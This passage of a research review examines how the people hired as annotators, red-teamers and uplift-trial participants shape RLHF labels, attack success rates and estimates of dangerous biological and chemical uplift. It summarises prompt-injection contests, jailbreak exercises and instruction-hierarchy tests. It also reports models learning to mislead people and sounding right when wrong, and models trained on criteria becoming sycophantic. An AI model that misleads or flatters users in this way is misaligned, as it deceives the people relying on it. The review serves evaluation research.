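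The original experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. Its human results still show that educated people with a financial reason to be accurate will accept most wrong answers from a model that has learned to sound right. The corrected version also supports the basic explanation. Without the text, the reward model couldn't check answers, much like an annotator who can't check them, and once it had the text, training made the model more accurate. Chandna and colleagues accept that models have learned to mislead people in real products, but attribute this to training on feedback from users, not paid annotators.

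### Do experts give better labels?

Hiring people who can check the answers helps only if the task requires knowledge that crowdworkers lack. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers on Prolific labelled material from TikTok for hate speech, and a specialist relabelled 120 items without seeing their answers. The specialist agreed with the majority on 88.3% of the items, and on 96.3% of those where the workers had been unanimous. Ordinary speakers of the language have most of the knowledge this task needs.

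Annotators, including experts, disagree more when they compare chatbot answers. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. The two experts gave different verdicts on half the pairs, counting ties as verdicts. On the 2,885 pairs where the members of each group agreed with each other, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Across the whole dataset, that figure ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how Jha resolved split votes.

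Both groups still ranked the dataset's six models in the same order, because many of the disagreements cancelled out. Jha estimates that a ranking of ten similar models would have an 86% chance of changing. A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so it may be more sensitive than a ranking to the choice of annotators. Jha did not test this.

These figures do not show that the experts were right. In the factual checks by Hosking and colleagues, a reference work could settle most disputes. Many comparisons in MultiPref probably had no answer that could be looked up, and two competent people could reasonably differ about them.

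Experts can disagree even where a mistake could be fatal. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about mental health. All three used the same rubric, which had eight factors covering safety and quality. The reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is the usual minimum. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm.

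Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists were applying different clinical philosophies. One approach put safety first, another tried to keep the person engaged, and a third gave more weight to culture. Averaging their scores can therefore produce a standard that none of them holds. Jafari and colleagues studied only three people, too few to establish how much psychiatrists disagree in general, but their results show that a developer's safety labels may depend on which psychiatrist it hires.

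### Checking expertise

Vendors have recruited many more people with degrees, but little public information exists about how they verify their qualifications. Mercor's AI interview may show whether a candidate can talk about a subject, but it is much weaker evidence that the candidate can find a subtle error in a long answer.

Researchers often test annotators' skill directly. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators practice examples and monitored their error rates, although most of the readers' occupations were self-reported. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) recruited 19 undergraduates to check mathematical answers and first required them to pass a mathematics and English test. A relevant test is probably more useful than a diploma because it measures ability at the task itself. But whoever writes the test has to know the right answers, which gets harder as models improve.

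Real experts are also expensive. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models that handle both images and text, researchers recruited specialists through Surge AI at $250 an hour. They still struggled to find people who could judge the hardest questions accurately. At that rate, a careful ten-minute comparison costs about $42, so the 162,000 comparisons in Anthropic's early project would have cost $6.75 million in pay alone.

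### Written grading criteria

An expert can instead write criteria for a good answer and leave the grading to someone else. For the ibuprofen question, a doctor might require that the answer relate the dose to the child's weight and not give a single number for all children. A person without medical training, or a language model, could check both points. Graders could then apply the doctor's criteria to thousands of answers, more than the doctor would have time to read.

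Some evidence suggests that criteria change what annotators notice. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, people who first checked for specific errors gave overall scores that depended more on those errors. Better instructions also raised the share of answers on which the specialists who worked on *Multimodal RewardBench* agreed unanimously about correctness, from 61% to 75%. The specialists became more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

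Experts are most useful in cases where the existing criteria are unclear. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), several language models label the same text, and researchers send experts some of the items on which the models disagree. The experts label each item and explain their choice without seeing the models' answers. A language model then uses their explanations to rewrite the labelling rules.

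But criteria don't cover mistakes that their author did not foresee, and a chatbot may learn to meet every criterion while still giving a bad answer. The psychiatrists' shared rubric didn't resolve their differences either, because they disagreed about what good care looks like.

Criteria can also reward the wrong signs directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into grading criteria, then trained a small Llama model to score well on them. The trained model agreed inappropriately with users 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that downplayed these values. The team had chosen values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it. But supportiveness sounds harmless, so a developer might include it without anticipating the problem.

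### Language models as judges

Developers can also ask a language model to compare the answers. The reward model for Claude 2, for example, was trained on people's judgments of helpfulness and an AI's judgments of harmlessness. A model judge is much cheaper than an expert and may draw on more medical knowledge than a typical crowdworker has, so it could remove some of the errors described above, but it also has its own biases.

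Jha tested three open models as judges, two from Qwen and one from Google, on 2,500 pairs from MultiPref. When Jha swapped the order of the two answers, the judges chose a different answer on 24–45% of the pairs. When one judge had to reply with a single character instead of a short structured record, its verdict stayed the same only 47.2% of the time. Of the 149 reversals between A and B, 146 went in the same direction. All three models were small enough to run on one workstation, and larger ones may be more consistent.

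Even on pairs where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, it agreed more with crowdworkers than with experts. The difference was 6.9 points for one judge, 5.2 for another and 3.7 for the third. One possible reason is that these models had learned from crowdworkers' preferences, but Jha could not test this without knowing what data their developers had used. The judge with the fewest reversals also leaned least towards crowdworkers, which counts against Jha's first explanation, that random errors in the experts' labels made judges seem to agree with experts less than they did.

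*Between Help and Harm* (2025) used a model to grade chatbots' replies to people in a mental health crisis. The model agreed with two human raters less closely than the raters agreed with each other. In *CLExEval* (2026), four model judges graded 142 pieces of clinical reasoning that experts had already failed. The judges had the rubric and the correct diagnosis, so a lack of information wouldn't explain any answer they passed. The paper concludes that plausible but wrong reasoning can mislead automated judges as well as people.

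### What does agreement with people prove?

According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026), researchers typically justify a model judge by reporting how often it agrees with human ratings. This is weak evidence if the people couldn't check the answers either. Suppose each question has two possible answers, human labels are right 80% of the time, and a judge agrees with 80% of the labels. At that agreement rate, the judge could be right anywhere from 60% of the time, if it disagrees only with correct labels, to 100% of the time, if it disagrees only with incorrect ones.

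A judge that shares annotators' preference for confident answers will agree with them more often than one that catches the errors they miss. If some annotators secretly used a chatbot, part of the agreement may be one language model agreeing with another. Jha recommends that anyone reporting a figure for agreement with "humans" specify which humans supplied the labels.

A model rater sometimes needs to make the same mistakes as people. *Justified or Just Convincing?* compared model raters with its 19 students to predict whether people could verify an answer, so a good model rater had to be wrong when the students were. The same rater would be a poor choice for deciding which answers are correct.

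Kim proposes using model judges alongside people instead of replacing them. The model rates every answer, and people rate a sample. In a simple version, suppose the model passes 82% of all answers. If it passes 80% of a random sample and experts pass 70% of the same sample, the estimate for the whole set is lowered by 10 percentage points, to 72%. People should rate more of the kinds of answer where the model predicts their ratings badly. The method corrects the model's average towards the human standard, so the result still depends on whether the people rating the sample can recognise a correct answer.

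People also miss many of an AI judge's mistakes when they review its work. In a test of *EduPanel* (2026), an AI judge for teaching videos, researchers planted errors in the judge's output and asked experts how far they agreed with it. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct output. They seldom changed their own ratings after seeing the judge's, whether the judge was right or wrong.

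## How do the people hired to attack a model shape red-teaming results?

The result of a red-teaming exercise is usually an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attackers got the model to misbehave. This rate depends on the model, who attacked it, what the organisers paid the attackers for, and who decided which attempts had worked, but developers often quote it as a property of the model alone.

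When language models attacked one another in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A success rate measured with weak attackers is therefore a poor guide to how often strong ones would succeed.

### Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented crowd of attackers. Anthropic recruited 324 people in the US, 307 through MTurk and 17 through Upwork, and asked them to "make the AI behave badly". They included the 115 general workers, mostly White, whose backgrounds Anthropic surveyed. Workers picked their own topics and usually talked to a model for up to four turns. At each turn they saw two answers and chose the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. They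 reported succeeding about 35% of the time.

MTurk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, while Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Together they made 38,961 attacks and earned at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack. Roughly 50 people made 80% of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each, while everyone else averaged fewer than 30. The dataset therefore mostly reflects what that small group thought of trying.

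The researchers also estimated each worker's skill using a reward model's harmfulness scores for the answers they obtained. Some workers were particularly effective, but adjusting for differences in skill barely changed the comparisons between models, partly because Anthropic had assigned workers to models at random.

Randomly assigning attackers to models makes the comparison fair, but the measured success rates still depend on how skilled the attackers are. Suppose skilled attackers succeed 20% of the time against one model and 10% against another, while unskilled attackers succeed 4% and 2% of the time. With any mix of the two groups, the first model will fail twice as often as the second. But the success rate against the first model could be anything from 4% to 20%, depending on the mix.

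Crowdworkers were best at finding failures that any reader can recognise. In a sample of 1,000 attacks, the most common subjects were discrimination, hate speech, violence, dishonest or otherwise unethical behaviour, and bullying. Some workers asked for instructions for making bombs or drugs, but Ganguli and colleagues doubted that these workers knew enough to tell whether the answers would work. No crowdworker attacked the models' ability to write code, although the training data included code. Anthropic's own staff found a class of successful attacks that does not appear in the crowdworkers' data.

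MTurk workers were paid by the task, so a weak attack earned as much as a serious one. As in other crowdwork, this rewarded quantity, and some workers reused a template, changing a word or two each time.

### Who decides that an attack has worked?

Three reviewers read each of the 1,000 sampled conversations and rated the attacker's success on the same scale. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was only 0.32 among the attacker and the three reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating.

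If 35% of attacks count as successes, two people judging at random would agree about 55% of the time. A kappa of 0.49 would then mean they agree about 77% of the time, so the verdict on nearly one attack in four would depend on which of them judged it.

The choice of judge can affect which model looks safer. Larger models trained with RLHF were no harder to attack than smaller ones according to the workers' own ratings, but they became steadily harder to attack as they grew according to the reward model's scores.

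Red-teaming results still vary when automated evaluators judge whether attacks succeeded. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. The researchers also applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models. The measured attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model.

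The evaluators agreed unanimously on 928 answers, nearly all of them harmless. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that a human judge had counted as successes. One evaluator rated Llama 3 as clearly more vulnerable than Llama 2. Another rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable, though that difference could be due to chance. The human judge found little difference between the two models.

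That human judge was one of the researchers, who could assess computer code but sometimes couldn't tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. The judge's background also matters when the conversation involves prejudice or insults, because some groups rate the same conversation as more harmful than others do.

### Bounties, prizes and specialists

OpenAI avoided most of this disagreement by testing rules that software can check, such as never revealing a PIN. For *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), it hired 127 remote workers across the US, with qualifications from high school diplomas to PhDs, and gave each ten assignments. The method gives clear results but can't cover failures that take judgement to identify, such as subtle prejudice.

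In addition to base pay, OpenAI offered a bounty of $30 for each person given the same assignment, and the workers who succeeded split the total equally. An assignment usually went to 17 people, which made the bounty $510, so six winners would get $85 each and a single winner would get the full amount. This rewards persistence against hard targets and discourages workers from sharing their methods, but it doesn't pay more for a severe or unusual failure.

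Workers broke the original model in 36.2% of assignments but only 1.5% of attempts. The first figure is more relevant to a determined attacker, and the second to someone who tries once. After OpenAI trained the model to resist, workers succeeded in 11.7% of assignments. They made an average of 52 attempts at each, up from 33, so the drop wasn't caused by workers giving up sooner. Adding a second model to check the answers lowered the rate to 7.1%.

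Public competitions attract many more attackers. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran one with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. They competed for $171,800, with prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a model. Rewarding quantity encourages people to reuse whatever works, though a prize for the first break also gives them a reason to attack models that nobody has beaten. The organisers chose the 44 scenarios in advance, so contestants had little reason to look for other harms.

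A later Gray Swan contest had 464 participants and a $40,000 prize pool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite Claude's low rate, attackers beat it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

A few skilled people strongly influenced these results too. One participant supplied 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Reusing a template in this way exposed a weakness that many models shared, whereas on MTurk it mostly produced filler.

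Counting successes can still mislead when some targets are easy. Dziemian and colleagues tried a sample of successful attacks on every model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weak model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had beaten Claude worked 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. A contest that pays the same for every success can therefore collect thousands of attacks from which researchers learn almost nothing about the strongest model. Gray Swan hid the models' names so that contestants could not choose targets by reputation. Most models faced 130 to 160 people each.

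The contest has returned several times in 2026, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger three-week public bounty sponsored by several AI developers. People may not remain the strongest attackers for long. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's automated attacker substantially outperformed people on scenarios from the 2025 contest, though OpenAI cautions that the system isn't better than people at everything.

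Developers can also pay specialists directly for their time. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven experts from a specialist company spent 144 hours attacking AI agents for about $20,000, or $139 an hour. Of their 2,894 submissions, 386 worked against at least one model, so each success cost about $52. The two Gray Swan contests paid less than $5 in prizes per success, partly because contestants who won nothing were not paid for their work.

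Specialists paid for their time can spend an afternoon on one difficult flaw without losing money. They are more likely than a general crowd to find flaws that take technical knowledge to recognize. But seven people with similar training may share blind spots and miss an insult that depends on local knowledge.

### Attackers who know the harm at first hand

Some researchers deliberately recruit people from groups that a model might harm. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul, which many employers and acquaintances regard as inferior. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to make chatbots express this prejudice. They judged their own 82 attempts, counting 52 as successes and 14 as ambiguous.

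Several participants drew on their own experience. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in some neighbourhoods wanted only tutors who had graduated from prestigious universities, and built an attack around such a parent. A contractor in California would be unlikely to think of this, or to recognise a polite version of the prejudice in the model's answer. The same participants might not know how to test a coding agent. Each received a flat $38 for the session, so they had no financial reason to prefer many easy attacks to a few revealing ones.

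Public exercises recruit more widely. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise, run with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that any adult living in the US could join. The 457 people who enrolled tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, mistakes from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film guide. The organisers then drew a second team from the 30 highest scorers. This finds skilled attackers efficiently, but someone good at extracting film spoilers may not be good at spotting prejudice.

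Another exercise, led by Singapore, covered nine countries and languages to find harms that depend on local culture. *STAR* (2024) warns that because most red teaming is in English, risks to speakers of other languages can go unnoticed.

| Exercise | Attackers | Pay | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 crowdworkers | By the task or hour | About 35% of attacks, by their own ratings |
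| Guo and colleagues | 127 remote workers | Base pay and a shared bounty | 1.5% of attempts on the original model |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | Nearly 2,000 contestants | Prizes | 3.4% of attempts |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 contestants | Prizes | 3.2% of attempts |
| *Render Before Reading* | 7 specialists | About $20,000 in total | 13% of submissions |
| Kim and colleagues | 20 people targeted by a stereotype | Flat fee | 63% of attempts, by their own ratings |

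These rates can't show which attackers were most skilled, because the two highest come from people who judged their own work, and each group attacked different models with different goals. The rate also depends on the denominator. The 3.4% for the 2025 competition is successes divided by attempts, but the organisers' own average, based on user sessions, is 12.7%.

### Why finding nothing proves little

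If a model has a serious flaw and each of 100 crowdworkers has an independent 1% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is about 37% (0.99^100). Thirty specialists, each with an independent 10% chance, would all miss it only about 4% of the time.

A developer who thought the flaw was 50% likely to exist should therefore lower that estimate to 27% if the crowd finds nothing, but to 4% if the specialists find nothing. The developer could report "no successful attacks" in either case.

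The calculation overstates the crowd's chance of finding the flaw because it assumes that everyone's attempts are independent. If the workers all draw on the same few ideas, 100 of them may be only as effective as 20 independent attackers, who would miss the flaw 82% of the time. If finding it takes knowledge that nobody in the pool has, hiring more people from that pool won't help. A successful attack is much stronger evidence than a failed one, because even a weak attacker's success shows that the model can be broken.

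Instructions also limit what attackers find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) adapted instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's, and gave them to an AI attacker. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. People might respond differently, but Feffer and colleagues are right that an exercise can't rule out harms that attackers weren't asked to look for. Anthropic, for example, chose not to suggest attacks involving code, to leave room for creativity.

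### What disturbing material does to workers and labels

Red-teamers read disturbing material, as content moderators do, but they also help create it, which *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) considers a distinct risk to their mental health. Many are contractors without the employment benefits that would help them get care. In interviews for *AURA* (2024), people who did this work described a kind of moral injury, in which being good at making a model produce harmful answers could make them feel worse about themselves.

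Anthropic's workers seem to have coped well. Fifteen of the people who reviewed attacks returned 49 surveys. On average, they rated how upset they felt at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4, and several said they enjoyed the work. But the survey was optional. These reviewers also earned at least $20 an hour, could skip any conversation after a preview, and had regular contact with the researchers, so their answers are a poor guide to how people feel under a strict quota.

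The South Korean participants fared worse. Their distress rose sharply during the 45 minutes, and they came to think that others valued their group less, although their individual self-esteem did not measurably change. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, such as a pounding heart or feelings of shame. Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, and people who found the task more frustrating also had larger increases in negative emotion, so the prejudice may not explain the whole effect. The team had also excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, which was responsible but may have removed people with especially relevant experience.

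Measures that protect workers can change the data. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) lists warnings, breaks, the right to opt out and a choice of topics among possible safeguards. Anthropic let its attackers avoid topics that upset them, and child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common topics in the sample. Workers may have avoided these topics or not thought of them. Either way, a small number of model failures on a topic may only mean that few people tried it.

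Skipping can bias the labels as well. Suppose 200 of 1,000 conversations contain a successful attack, and reviewers skip a quarter of those because the preview upsets them, but none of the others. They will find 150 successes in 950 conversations, or 16% instead of 20%, and the skipped conversations will probably include the worst attacks. A developer can correct for this only by recording what people skipped and finding someone willing to review it.

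There is less evidence about how distress affects the judgements people do make. One South Korean participant described passively accepting the chatbot's prejudice instead of contesting it. Someone in that state might stop pushing the model or start rating its answers as less harmful, but a single account can't show how often this happens.

Some teams give workers a prepared list of prompts, and one person interviewed for *AURA* found it reassuring not to have invented them. Using a list may ease workers' guilt, but it also means teams lose the workers' imagination, which is the main reason for hiring people to attack a model.

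## How do the chosen participants shape estimates of dangerous uplift?

Human uplift studies test whether AI helps people carry out dangerous procedures, usually by comparing people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet. Uplift is the difference in how often the two groups succeed. If 30% succeed with AI and 10% without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a threefold increase in the success rate. These studies test the danger more directly than red-teaming does, because getting a model to describe a dangerous procedure doesn't show that an amateur could carry it out.

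Most of the trials about weapons concern biology, though one large study also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so participants do harmless laboratory work that takes similar skills, answer difficult questions, or write plans for experts to grade.

The result depends on the model, but also on how much the participants already know, how well they use AI, how hard they try, and whether the people without AI obey the rule against using it. Prior knowledge alone can make a large difference. Suppose AI triples everyone's odds of success, meaning the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing:

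| Participants | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 1% | 3% | 2 points | 2.9 |
| People with some training | 50% | 75% | 25 points | 1.5 |
| Experts | 95% | 98% | 3 points | 1.03 |

AI raises the odds of success by the same factor for beginners, people with some training, and experts. For beginners and experts, that is a difference of only two or three percentage points, so a trial with either group would need a huge sample to detect it. Which group gains the most also depends on the measure, since people with some training gain the most in percentage points, while beginners gain the most as a ratio.

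### The first trials

The research organisation RAND ran one of the earliest trials, using models from the summer of 2023. It randomly assigned 15 small teams to plan a biological attack with or without AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts' ratings of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. With so few teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The teams also used public models that sometimes refused to help, so the trial partly measured people's skill at getting round refusals.

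In 2024, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students who had studied some biology. Access to GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Neither gain was statistically significant, but a trial of students alone would have produced a much lower estimate than a trial of experts.

Both trials asked for written answers. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) instead had ten people carry out a common laboratory procedure that takes about three days. The participants were employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US who had no experience in a biology laboratory. Three of the five people with ChatGPT finished the procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, random assignment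 would still produce a gap at least that large in its favour about a quarter of the time.

The second attempts are harder to interpret because experts gave advice to people who were stuck. Four of the five people with AI had succeeded by the end. The paper reports three successes in the control group, but the individual attempts it describes include only two.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, since a trial can't detect much uplift if most of the control group succeeds. But if the task is too hard, almost nobody will complete it with AI either. The researchers also think such studies will usually be too small for tests of statistical significance, and should focus on recording how people use AI and where they fail.

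### 153 novices in a laboratory

The research organisation Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial of AI uplift so far between June and August 2025 in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial recruited 153 people around Boston through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events, and that 81% of them were undergraduates. They worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus, over 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

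Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Biologists and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, had expected 27% and 12%. Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, from a rate of 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

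Other results were more favourable to AI. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On one of the core tasks, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The trial is good evidence against a very large benefit for these novices with these models, but not against a modest one.

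Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result, which surprised them, and one another's predictions. They also thought that if a future trial showed a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. If choosing different participants can change the measured uplift several-fold, it can also change these risk estimates.

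### Novices at a computer

A study by Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found a much larger effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people on eight sets of biology problems that could be solved at a computer. Those with AI were "4.16 times more accurate", but this figure is a ratio of odds. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly 3.4 times as high.

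Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy spent two months on the written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did the coding and long-form tasks, usually one each. The results on six of the eight sets of problems therefore rest on only ten people. Comparing each person's results with and without AI removes the effect of differences in ability between people, but it doesn't make the ten representative of novices in general.

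Some participants in both groups had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, so they are better stand-ins for an attacker who has practised with AI than for one trying it for the first time.

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. So the result does not show that a novice with AI knows more than a virologist, or would outscore one who also had AI.

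The contrast with Active Site probably comes more from the tasks than from the people. A participant can copy a correct answer from a chatbot into a form, but still has to carry out a laboratory procedure by hand. In the Scale AI study, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the most relevant scientific paper for a long virology task, and the group without AI scored 0.58, slightly above the AI group's 0.53. AI may help much less once people no longer have to find the right source, though the researchers also left out part of the instructions for this task by mistake.

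### Where does a novice's knowledge begin and end?

These trials all describe their participants as novices or inexperienced, but the participants' backgrounds differ. Active Site accepted anyone with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, so students who had attended years of lectures could take part. Half of its participants were studying a biological subject. Scale AI and SecureBio relied on participants to report their own backgrounds.

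For chemical and biological weapons, Amazon required participants to have taken at least one college-level course in a related subject, but excluded anyone with a degree in it or equivalent experience. For nuclear weapons, it set no minimum and a maximum of two courses. Staff invited more than 7,000 people through professors, mailing lists and social media, and checked the backgrounds of more than 2,000 who registered. The final study had 527 participants, making it one of the largest on these weapons.

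These limits match an attacker with some technical education but no expertise. They exclude chemistry graduates, who may be more dangerous, and nearly all complete beginners, so Amazon's results don't measure how much AI would help either group.

Gupta and colleagues divided the participants for each type of weapon into three groups. One planned an attack with only a search engine, another planned with an unreleased Amazon model, and a third planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise the plan on the second. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. Amazon counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, equaled at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch with AI and in plans revised with it.

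Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon changed the model's training and filters, and reports that the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a second test.

Nobody revised a plan without AI, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from having another day to think. The comparison between plans written from scratch does not have this problem, which is a good reason for Amazon to require improvement in both comparisons. But this requirement will also miss some real improvements. For instance, AI helped people revise the operational parts of the chemical plans, but the study did not count this as material uplift.

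In the Scale AI study, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and contained more step-by-step lists. Expert graders who don't know which answers involved AI may also recognise the AI's style or give credit for thoroughness. The laboratory trials largely avoid this problem because they used instruments to measure whether participants had produced the right result.

### Practice with AI

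A trial measures how much help people manage to get from a model, which may be much less than the model can offer. In the Scale AI study, people with AI scored 0.25 on one molecular biology test, while the best model working alone scored 0.49. On another test, the scores were 0.42 and 0.61. Many participants would have done better by copying the best model's answers.

The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general test, on which people with AI scored 0.28 and the best model alone scored 0.21. Some participants had found questions from this test online, so their advantage may not have come entirely from working with the models.

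Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity, education and other fields. One, who worked for an AI company, thought that someone who had never used a chatbot would gain little at first but might succeed on the same task after six months of practice. If so, a trial of beginners will underestimate the risk from people who have time to learn. Researchers can train participants, recruit people with a known level of skill, or make sure the groups are equally experienced, as Amazon tried to do with its three groups.

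Active Site gave all participants four hours of training before assigning them to groups. Yet 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a laboratory problem, and some hardly used AI at all. Better training might therefore have raised the success rate, but the trial offers little direct evidence that it would have. On the only task where enough people succeeded to allow a comparison, those who used AI more did no better, and earlier experience with AI made no clear difference.

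A later analysis of the same trial attributes more of the participants' failures to the models. In one task, participants first had to choose materials from a list, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them finished the task, which made it look as though most had failed for lack of practical skill.

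For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested both right and wrong materials. By their last attempt, only 29 people were using the right materials and the right method, so the success rate for people with a workable plan was 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled participants, and handled badly written prompts much better. Participants' skill with AI may therefore matter less in future trials, and Active Site's result is a poor guide to what the same novices could do with current models.

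### Effort and pay

Volunteers can lose interest much sooner than a determined attacker, who might work for years. Active Site paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the study. About 84% attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, and almost equal numbers in the two groups attended fewer, so the result is unlikely to be due to one group giving up sooner. But attendance does not show that participants tried as hard as someone with a strong motive would.

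Most people who did the written tasks for Scale AI and SecureBio also earned an hourly wage, with no reward for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues argue that this gave the control group little reason to cheat. It also gave everyone less reason to persist with a hard question. A large bonus for success would probably increase effort in both groups, but would tempt the control group to use AI secretly.

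Amazon tried to make its exercise more realistic by giving each participant a fictional attacker's life history and motives. This may help people plan from the attacker's point of view, but it can't give them the attacker's commitment. More generally, Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that researchers can't recruit the people they most want to study, so they have to use students or professionals with different motives.

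AI developers also recruit test subjects from the companies that supply their annotators. For a trial of Claude 4, Anthropic hired people through Sepal AI and Mercor, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The participants with AI used a version of Claude without safeguards.

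People who work for data vendors may have more practice with chatbots than the general public, which would tend to raise measured uplift. They may also be used to finishing tasks quickly. With eight to ten people in a group, one exceptional participant can noticeably change the average. Still, Zhang and colleagues report that the notable uplift in this trial was one reason Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards.

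### When the control group uses AI

Secret use of AI by the control group, known as contamination, shrinks the measured uplift, and so does any failure to use AI in the group that has it. If AI helps everyone who uses it by the same amount, then:

observed uplift = true uplift × (share of AI group using AI − share of control group using AI)

Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% with it, so the true uplift is 20 percentage points. If 90% of the AI group and 30% of the control group use AI, their success rates will be 28% and 16%. The observed uplift is 12 points, and the ratio of the success rates falls from 3 to 1.75. To detect the smaller difference as reliably, the researchers would need roughly 2.8 times as many participants.

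Researchers who know how many people used AI can correct the estimate. Here they would divide 12 by 0.6 to recover the true 20 points. But if they believed only 5% of the control group had used AI, they would divide by 0.85 and get about 14. The correction also assumes that AI helps people who use it secretly as much as it helps everyone else.

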